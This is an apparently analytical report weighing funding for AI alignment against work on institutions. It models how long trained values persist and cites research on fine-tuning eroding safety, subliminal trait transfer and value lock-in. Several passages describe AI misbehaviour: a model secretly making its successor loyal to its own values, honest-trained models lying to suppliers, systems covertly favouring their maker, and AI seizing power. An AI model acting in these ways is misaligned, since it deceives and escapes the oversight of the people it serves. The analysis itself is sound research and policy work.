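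Concern for third parties fares worst under competition. Someone whose town believes a false news story wasn't a customer of the AI system that wrote it, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. If a lawsuit has a 5% chance of succeeding, damages have to exceed $2,000 to make a $100 gain unprofitable. El and Zou observe that in their own examples the public usually bears the harm, and companies may answer for it only if a court finds them liable. Left alone, competition would probably produce AI systems that are dependable, obedient and fairly honest with regular customers, but careless about everyone else.

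A customer who gets good service may have no reason to care about an AI system's final aims. Suppose two systems manage a pension equally well, but if they ever had money of their own, one would spend it on medical research and the other on monuments. The pensioner can't tell them apart and has little reason to pay more for either. Developers can therefore choose either aim without losing her business, but she also gives them no incentive to choose the better one.

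## Estimating how long values trained in today would last

A developer that trains a model to prefer medical research to monuments must make that choice again for the next one, and companies now replace their models every few months. If later developers choose differently, the first choice affects only what the old model did while it was in use. The foundation's $100 million could therefore influence how wealth is used in fifty years only if something preserves the effect. Persistence (K) measures the chance of that.

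Values trained into today's AI systems could last in three ways. Developers could train the same values into each new model, so that the values outlast any one model. Today's systems could pass on their own values by writing training material for their successors and helping to build them. Early systems could also help people draft laws and contracts that reflect their values and stay in force after the systems are gone. One route can work when another fails. A bankrupt company would stop training its values into new models, but a treaty that its model had helped to draft might survive.

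### How values could become permanent

Holden Karnofsky's essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history relied partly on the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his treatment of this idea was hand-wavy and backed only by some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not an in-depth report. In 2022, Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman set out the argument in detail in *AGI and Lock-in*.

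A feature of society can be called locked in from a certain moment if its long-run fate was uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay constant. If America and China each had a chance of dominating the world and one of them succeeded, the winner's government might still change a great deal over the centuries, but many of the futures the loser would have created would no longer be possible.

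Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds police and army robots that obey it. It stores copies of the system in many places so that no single fire or attack can destroy them all. The AI systems that do the daily enforcement keep learning and might drift, so the government regularly reloads the original to check them, as if Americans could still ask James Madison what their constitution meant. Two rival countries could bind each other to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military systems obeyed it.

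The argument makes permanence technically plausible, but it assumes a government that already knows how to align the enforcing system. The original system would also have to apply its instructions to situations its designers never imagined, and copying vague instructions exactly doesn't clarify them.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill argued more broadly against the view that the effects of most present actions will fade over very long periods. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on which of several possible events happened earlier. MacAskill looked for effects that could easily not have happened, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the future better or worse.

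He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but thinks values could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Values have changed partly because people die and can't choose what their children will believe. A digital mind needn't die, and its designers can choose its preferences. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself in the 1950s, copies of it could have filled the Politburo and the army indefinitely. People might also learn to edit their own minds, which would let a zealot choose to become incapable of doubt.

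The usual sources of disruption could disappear as well. Inventors might eventually run out of major discoveries. One country might become too strong for any rival to challenge, or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever settled a star system first could keep it.

A world government that could at first hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Temporary influence over AI systems could therefore matter for a very long time if it came just before such a process began.

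Even so, he expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by only about a third. This figure is his judgement, and it includes the effects of human extinction and AI takeover, though he attributes most of the reduction to other causes.

### The record of rulers who tried

MacAskill lists religious and political purges as evidence that powerful people will try to entrench their values, but these attempts failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics and making Anglican services compulsory. Hitler crushed his rivals within the Nazi party in 1934, but foreign armies ended his regime eleven years later. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, but a foreign army overthrew it after less than four years in power.

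The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, achieved its aim. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But destroying a rival belief is easier than controlling what your own successors believe. The best example for MacAskill's view is the American constitution, which has helped liberal values survive for more than two centuries, though in modified form.

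MacAskill argues that death, the inability to determine the next generation's values and interference from other countries have limited anyone who wanted to control the future, and that changes in technology and politics could remove these limits. The limits fit the failures above, since Mary died without an heir who shared her faith, and the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge had enemies abroad. The argument addresses known causes of failure well, but a state run by AI systems might fail in new ways. For example, if its army consisted of copies of one model, a trick that worked on one copy could work on all of them at once.

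Competition could keep changing values too, since owners who carefully check each successor AI may fall behind reckless owners. A world government would end competition between countries, but its departments might still compete for money and computing power.

Those in charge might also change their minds. MacAskill grants that a dictator could give up power or reflect at length, but thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue back. Reflection wouldn't necessarily erase the influence of today's values, because people who start with different values may reach different conclusions. If careful thinkers all reached the same conclusions, the exact starting values would matter little, as long as they allowed reflection.

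Robin Hanson would rather rely on contracts than on permanent values. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI system's values were benign and that every system it created would share them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argued that it would be cheaper and safer for older generations to save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. For example, a fund might pay its AI managers a fee for each year they kept a certain hospital open. Hanson expects later generations to honour such contracts because breaking them could unravel the contract law they also depend on.

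A commenter described how people could lose everything without anyone breaking a contract. Hyperinflation would wipe out old fortunes, and a hundred trillion AI systems could outvote ten billion people and choose to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. Hanson's proposal has the advantage that nobody needs to understand an AI system's mind, but it preserves a loyalty only while the fee is worth having and a trusted court will enforce it.

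### What further training does to a model's values

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant and teach it how to behave. They or their customers may later fine-tune it for a particular job. Each later step can weaken what the model learned before.

By 2023, researchers had undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten hostile examples, according to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026). Work from 2025 suggested that the stage at which a model learns something can affect how long it lasts. In *Value Drifts* (2025), models' stances on several topics shifted sharply at the start of supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates sample answers, and hardly moved in later training on people's preferences. Another team found that new fine-tuning quickly erases old fine-tuning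 but does far less damage to behaviour learned in pretraining, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

Developers who want values to last might therefore do better to teach them in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. About 1% of one model's training text was extra stories, articles and reports in which AI systems faced temptation and behaved well. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra text. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the figures were 34% and 9%, so the gap narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

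A model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI systems chose the bad action 51% of the time before post-training, but behaved better than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. What a model learns early can therefore persist, fade or even help produce the opposite behaviour.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had an AI model add short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written list of values. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, models trained on them from the start chose the risky, misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than models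 trained on them late. The difference was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training.

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of every model, though those taught the values from the start still did better. Protection against misuse weakened sharply, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the old safety examples, the rate returned to about 2% and the models recovered most of their values.

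The two experiments gave different results on timing. In the one by Tice and colleagues, adding the extra text only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding it throughout, with 15.2% bad choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. In the other experiment, late additions had little effect on the dilemma results. The difference may come from the tests, since much of the text that Tice and colleagues added described situations similar to their test questions. Timing matters to the foundation because late training is cheap enough to repeat for every model, while redoing pretraining is expensive.

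Commercial models are far larger than these and also go through long reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Neither team tested whether values survive this training. Some evidence suggests that the right kind of reinforcement learning helps values last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then deliberately fine-tuned it on harmful material. Its scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 without the earlier rewards. The protection was much weaker on two health tests, where it reduced the average fall by only 0.07.

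The wrong rewards can remove good conduct quickly. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned rules of conduct from humans and then moved to a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. Their chance of breaking a rule rose from under 1% to over 99% before they had encountered each situation five times. Networks that kept training on their old experience continued to follow the rules almost perfectly. These learners are much simpler than a language model, but the setup resembles a company training an honest sales agent and then rewarding it only for sales.

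Together, the experiments suggest that trained values need maintenance. Mixing a small amount of the old training material into later training can preserve them with little downside, but only if the people doing the later training still have that material and want to use it.

### What models pass on to their successors

Developers can easily copy written values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to use without permission, so a rival could train its own models on the same text. Getting a model to act on the text in new situations is harder. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts much like those in a blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems did improve behaviour in tests unlike the training text. Training that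 generalises in this way has a better chance of remaining useful in situations that today's developers can't foresee.

AI systems already write much of what other models learn from. Tice and colleagues used six models to write almost 15 million documents, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write the test questions. In the other pretraining experiment, a single Qwen model commented on 51 million documents. Minder and colleagues report that AI companies now use substantial computing power to generate training text at pretraining scale. Even if people make every decision about a new model, the systems that write its training text have many chances to influence it.

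Some of this influence may be invisible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, though the lists never mentioned them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary sentences. Training a model on paraphrases written by another model that loved a particular animal raised the trained model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. Anyone checking the text for bias would have missed this or expected the opposite result.

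The transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student model often became more likely to name colours related to its teacher's favourite. A successor might similarly inherit a value close to, but not the same as, the intended one.

We can't yet conclude that whole moral outlooks spread this way. A favourite animal is a very simple trait, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may matter much less when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

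AI systems could have far more influence if they designed their successors. In one scenario that Tice and colleagues used, a model is asked to do this. It can give its successor the goals in the developers' specification, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers count the first choice as aligned. By that standard, an aligned system doesn't try to preserve its own values, so those values last only if the developers keep asking for them.

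*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to testing what models do when they have the choice. In its 54 runs, six models repeatedly revised themselves, and a core of shared values survived. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet settled on a stable version in every run, after rejecting about 70% of their own drafts. GPT-4o settled in only one of nine runs. Models were most likely to settle when they were free to change themselves however they liked. These results are mildly encouraging about drift, but nobody rewarded the models for profit or put them in competition. Some values also belonged to only a few of the models, so what persists may depend on whose model does the revising.

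### The arithmetic of ten generations

Suppose each new generation of models keeps the intended values with probability k, and that values once lost never return. The chance that they survive n generations is

K = kⁿ

If 90% of the values carry over from each generation to the next (k = 0.9), about 35% remain after ten generations and about 0.5% after 50. If 99% carry over (k = 0.99), about 90% remain after ten generations and about 61% after 50. For the values to have a 90% chance of surviving 100 generations, the risk of losing them in each generation could be only about 0.1%.

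Small changes between versions can add up unnoticed. If each version differed from the previous one by 1%, a developer who tolerated differences of 2% would approve every version, yet the tenth could differ from the original by almost 10%. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving systems, therefore measures drift from the first model instead of the previous one. Reloading the original in the scenario from *AGI and Lock-in* serves the same purpose.

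Nobody knows the true value of k, and this uncertainty raises the chance of very long survival. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. The chance of surviving 100 generations is then about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that k is 0.99. Using the average, 0.945, would give only 0.35%.

The risk may also change over time. MacAskill describes an escape velocity, in which each period of security makes the next one safer. If the risk of losing the values started at 10% and halved with every generation, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 10% in every generation, they would almost certainly disappear eventually.

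Developers might also restore values that AI systems have lost, as they did by mixing in old safety examples. If each generation had a 10% chance of losing the values and a 50% chance of recovering them after a loss, the systems would have them about 83% of the time in the long run. But those repairs depend on later developers' work, so today's research deserves only part of the credit.

Over ten generations, a low estimate of K might be 5%, a middle one 35% and a high one 80%. The low estimate assumes a loss of about 25% per generation, which could happen if later training rewarded only profit and nobody maintained the values. The middle estimate assumes a steady 10% risk per generation. The high estimate assumes the risk keeps falling, which could happen if developers learned to check successors reliably or an institution began to enforce the values. The experiments don't measure these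 rates directly, since none followed a model's values through ten generations of commercial development.

### When the values are wrong

If values trained today last, any mistakes in them will last too. If Europeans had been able to fix their morals permanently in 1700, they might have made slavery permanent. MacAskill worries that something like this could happen even without a dictator. Moral progress may depend on new generations seeing things differently, and people who could design their successors might, with the best intentions, remove that disagreement.

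The alternative is to keep AI systems correctable, so that people can still retrain them or shut them down. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the values developers train in today are good. If those values are permanent, the chance of ending up with good ones stays at 70%. If the systems are correctable, and people would fix bad values 80% of the time but wrongly replace good ones 10% of the time, the chance rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 87%.

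The result depends on who makes the corrections. With these numbers, correctability stops helping if the people in control would replace good values more than about 34% of the time. MacAskill thinks that anyone who became a global dictator would be unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a system with firm values might be safer than one that obeyed such a person. The case for correctability is also weaker if developers are very likely to get the values right at first. If their chance were 95% instead of 70%, correctability would help only if people wrongly replaced good values less than about 4% of the time.

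Nobody is close to 95% confident now. Models trained to be honest still lie to simulated suppliers, and people disagree about what good values are. This favours training AI systems to behave well while keeping them correctable, and leaving any attempt to make their values permanent until much later. But willingness to accept correction is also a trained trait. If each generation had a 10% chance of losing it, there would be only about a 35% chance that people could still correct the tenth.

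Correctability also lowers K in the foundation's estimate, because people may deliberately replace the values developers train in today. A calculation that included only those values would count every replacement as a loss, even one that fixed a mistake. The benefit of such corrections belongs in the fifth quantity, the quality of the outcome when today's trained values don't decide it.

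## Weighing alignment work against work on institutions, with numbers

The foundation can now combine the estimates. Let x be the share of long-run resources whose use depends on values that developers train in today:

x = W × D × K

Let A be the quality of the outcome where those values decide it, on a scale from 0 for worthless to 1 for the best that could realistically happen. Let Q be the quality everywhere else, where incentives, law and any later values decide. The expected value of the future is then

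V = xA + (1 − x)Q

A small gain in A raises V by x times its size, and a small gain in Q raises V by (1 − x) times its size. Suppose x is 0.27, A is 0.4 and Q is 0.6, so V is about 0.55. If the alignment proposal raised A by 0.1, V would rise by 0.027. If the institutions proposal raised Q by 0.1, V would rise by 0.073.

### Whether values matter more as AI systems get richer

Today's trained values matter more as AI systems gain economic power, but only in proportion to discretion (D) and persistence (K). If D is 0.5 and K is 0.2, raising the share of the world's resources that AI systems direct (W) from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the share whose use is determined by today's trained values (x) from 0.01 to only 0.06.

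Those values could even lose influence while the systems got richer. If owners responded with tighter mandates and D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, x would end up at 0.006, below its starting value.

The opposite is probably more likely, because D rises with W across the low, middle and high cases for AI-directed wealth. W is almost five times as large in the high case as in the low one, but W × D is about 66 times as large. A funder looking for early signs that values matter more should therefore check how often owners still overrule their AI managers, as well as how much money the systems handle.

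### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrative. The last column gives (1 − x) ÷ x. For work on A to be worth as much as work on Q, a unit of effort must improve A that many times as much as it would improve Q.

| W | D | K | x | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | about 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 | about 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 | about 0.5 |

AI systems are equally rich and equally free in the top two rows, which differ only in persistence. In the top row, later developers have probably replaced the values that today's developers chose. Raising K from 0.2 to 0.9 improves V only if A is higher than Q.

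In the bottom row, AI systems direct nearly everything, few people can overrule them, and their values have lasted. In that case, alignment work is worth funding even if it improves A only slightly more than half as much as the same effort would improve Q.

The earlier estimates of W, D and K give an even wider range. Together, the low estimates give an x of 0.0005 and a required ratio of about 2,000. The middle estimates give an x of 0.042 and a ratio of about 23, and the high estimates give an x of 0.53 and a ratio of about 0.9.

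A funder who thinks the three cases are equally likely should average x, not the ratios, because V is linear in x. The average x is about 0.19, which gives a required ratio of about 4. Averaging the ratios would give more than 670 and make alignment work look hopeless. More than 90% of the average x comes from the high case, so most of the expected benefit of better values comes from futures in which AI systems have a lot of power. Training methods that work only while owners watch closely would miss most of that benefit.

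These ratios compare equal gains in percentage points, but it is also reasonable to compare equal proportional cuts in each shortfall. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a related model, in which the value of the future is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century (survival) multiplied by how good the future is if civilisation avoids one (quality). With survival at 80% and quality at 10%, an extra percentage point of quality is worth 8 times as much as an extra point of survival. Removing 1% of the shortfall in quality is worth 36 times as much as removing 1% of the shortfall in survival, because quality is 90 points short of 100% and survival is only 20 points short.

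The answer here can also reverse if we compare closing equal shares of the remaining gaps instead of gaining equal points. Suppose x is 0.27, A is 0.2 and Q is 0.8. A one-point gain in Q raises V 2.7 times as much as a one-point gain in A. But closing 1% of the gap between A and a perfect score adds about 0.0022 to V, while closing 1% of the gap for Q adds about 0.0015. The second comparison is more useful if improvements get harder to find as quality rises, which seems plausible for both kinds of work.

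### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats A and Q as separate, but badly aligned systems can damage institutions. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario in which a government council relies on AI systems built by a company called Apex. The systems subtly favour Apex. When the president proposes blocking one of Apex's mergers, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails.

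Suppose each point gained in A also raises Q by a tenth of a point, because better systems give officials more honest advice. At x = 0.06, a point of A is then worth

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.154

instead of 0.06, and the required ratio falls from about 16 to about 6. The tenth is a guess. But even a weak link like this matters a lot when x is small, since most of the benefit of better values then comes through the institutions they affect.

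Better institutions can also improve A, for example if liability makes developers test their systems more carefully. This changes the ratio much less. Even if each point of Q raised A by half a point, a point of Q would be worth 0.97 instead of 0.94.

Work on institutions can also change x. If a new law cut D from 0.5 to 0.4 in the 0.27 case, x would fall to about 0.22. With A at 0.3 and Q at 0.6, V would rise by about 0.016, as much as if Q had risen by 0.022 instead. With A at 0.8, the same law would lower V by about 0.011, because the systems it restrains would have done better than the institutions restraining them. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would instead raise W and D, and might also raise Q by preventing a war. A treaty that enforced certain trained values would raise K.

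The biggest problem for the formula is a seizure of power. If one AI system took control soon, while it still had the values developers are training in now, x would rise to nearly 1. Assadi's 5 to 10% chance of runaway self-improvement in software can stand in for the chance of a seizure here, though the two are not the same. With a 10% chance that x is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 0.06, the expected x is 0.154 and the required ratio is about 5.5. With a 5% chance of a seizure, the ratio is about 8. If the 10% chance of a seizure and the link between A and Q both apply, the ratio falls to about 3.5.

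Institutions might also help prevent the seizure. If A is 0.1 and Q is 0.6, cutting the probability of a seizure from 10% to 9% is worth about as much as raising Q by half a percentage point. Alignment work could cut that probability too, since a well-aligned system would be less likely to attempt a seizure.

People could also seize power with the help of AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes military systems trained to obey a head of state rather than the law, and systems secretly loyal to a company's leaders. The new rulers' values would then determine how resources are used, so x might stay low while Q collapsed. Intent alignment alone could make this easier by giving the plotters perfectly obedient soldiers. Auditing AI systems for secret loyalties would help against both kinds of seizure, and 80,000 Hours counts alignment audits among the more tractable options. An auditing project belongs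 in both of the foundation's proposals.

Finally, alignment work might do the least good in the futures where x is highest. Forethought gives a similar example for survival. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible; if badly run, it has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they saved is 1.9% of the best possible, not 10%, the average of the two worlds.

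Suppose the foundation faces two equally likely worlds. In a careful one, x is 0.02 and a grant raises A by 10 points because developers use the research. In a reckless one, x is 0.52 and the same grant raises A by only 1 point because developers mostly ignore it. The expected gain in V is (0.02 × 10 + 0.52 × 1) ÷ 2, or 0.36 points. Multiplying the average x of 0.27 by the average gain in A of 5.5 points would give about 1.5 points, roughly four times too much. The foundation should therefore ask whether companies under heavy competitive pressure would use the methods it pays for. An inexpensive test that fits into an existing training schedule might do more good than a better one that delays a release by six months.

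### Mistakes that distort the inputs

The fact that an AI-run fund reinvests 95% of its returns doesn't show what it will eventually buy. Someone who mistakes saving for a final aim will set A near zero for every successful system. They will then support any law that shrinks D, including laws that stop well-aligned systems from doing good. Carlsmith's worry that a system may start to value money for its own sake belongs in K, because it is about losing the trained values.

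Counting wealth that AI systems manage without discretion makes x too large, because an obedient manager's own values have little effect on its decisions. A forecast makes this mistake if it adds up the money AI systems will manage but leaves out who can overrule them. With W at 0.6, D at 0.5 and K at 0.2, using W in place of x overstates the importance of trained values tenfold.

People who expect competition to eliminate good values often don't say how fast this would happen, which in effect assumes that selection is instant and sets x to zero from the start. A claim about selection needs both a growth gap and a date. In the earlier example, owners who gave away a tenth of their returns kept nearly all of their 99% share for 30 years, but would have only about 1% after 300 years. Selection at that speed barely changes x if the decisions that matter most come within 30 years, but it would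 be wrong to ignore it over longer periods.

The other common mistake is to compare whole causes when deciding where the next unit of effort should go. Someone might argue that alignment should get the money because the values of AI systems could determine the whole future. Someone else might reply that no system's values matter without working courts. Both could be right, but they would still need to estimate what another $100 million would change.

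### What the next $100 million would buy

The value of extra effort on a problem depends on the problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* presents 80,000 Hours' definitions of these as three ratios that are multiplied together. Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved. Solvability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from a given contribution. The essay argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

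Published figures on neglectedness fit the foundation's two proposals poorly. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, with spending of up to $1 billion a year. It says only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. But the analysis behind the first figure, McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), counted about 600 people in technical work and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Nearly half of the people counted as working on alignment may therefore be working on institutions.

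Commenters pointed out that McAleese's count leaves out many academics who work on safety without calling it that, and includes whole institutes where only part of the institute works on advanced AI. Much of the technical work it counts concerns security and obedience rather than the quality of a system's own aims. It lists only one organisation, with three staff, under "value learning", though some work at other organisations surely touches on it.

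Funding is growing faster than these headcounts suggest. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These amounts total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice. The bulletin doesn't separate alignment from governance, so it doesn't show which is getting more crowded.

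*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. If each doubling does about the same amount of good, a grant of a given size does more good in a smaller field. For a rough calculation, suppose a person costs $1 million a year, including computing, so $100 million pays for 100 people for a year. Adding them to 600 alignment researchers provides about 0.22 of a doubling, since log₂(700 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.22. The same 100 people would provide about 0.26 of a doubling if added to the 500 in governance and advocacy, and about 1.8 doublings if added to the 40 working on AI and the concentration of power.

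For the two grants to be worth the same, doubling alignment work must improve A by some multiple of the amount that doubling the other field would improve Q. The table below gives that multiple, using these figures and the three values of x.

| x | Compared with governance and advocacy (500 people) | Compared with power concentration (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 19 | about 127 |
| 0.27 | about 3.2 | about 22 |
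| 0.65 | about 0.6 | about 4.4 |

Neglectedness therefore hardly matters if the institutions proposal means AI governance in general, but it matters a lot if it means the small field. The second comparison probably overstates the case for the small field. Doubling a field of 40 people is much easier than doubling one of 500, but it may also achieve much less, because power concentration is only one of the things that determine Q. By the same formula, $100 million would provide more than five doublings for the three people listed under value learning. Three people can't usefully absorb a hundred new colleagues in a year, so the formula breaks down for tiny fields.

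Solvability is the least certain part. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, doubling the resources spent on a problem might solve 10 to 100% of an easy one but only 1% of a slow one. At 1% per doubling, solving a tenth of the problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. There seem to be no published estimates of this kind for either of the foundation's proposals. 80,000 Hours says it can't yet tell how tractable power concentration is, because so few people have tried anything. It also says there are no convincing proposals yet for preventing gradual disempowerment.

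Progress on institutions may be slower, according to Forethought, because a company or foundation can pay for alignment research on its own, while new rules need the agreement of governments, often several. Forethought estimates that work on improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on avoiding catastrophe, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. The foundation can't apply those factors directly to its own choice, because both proposals are largely work on quality. Forethought includes deciding what AI systems should be aligned with in that category, along with many institutional questions.

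The foundation still has a reason not to write off a field that nobody has explored. Work on AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, and became easier after early funding helped people build organisations and identify useful projects. The same could happen with work on AI and power concentration, although 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire.

The foundation can split its money between the proposals. If each doubling does the same good, the first few million dollars added to a small field do much more than the last few. Suppose x is 0.27 and a doubling of alignment work improves A 20 times as much as a doubling of the power-concentration field improves Q. If the foundation had to choose one, it should choose the smaller field, because alignment would need a ratio of 22 to match it. But it would do about 12% better by giving roughly $48 million to that field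 and $52 million to alignment. If the smaller field could sensibly hire only ten people this year, the foundation could give it $10 million and spend the other $90 million on alignment. That $10 million would still buy more of a doubling in the smaller field than $100 million would buy in alignment.
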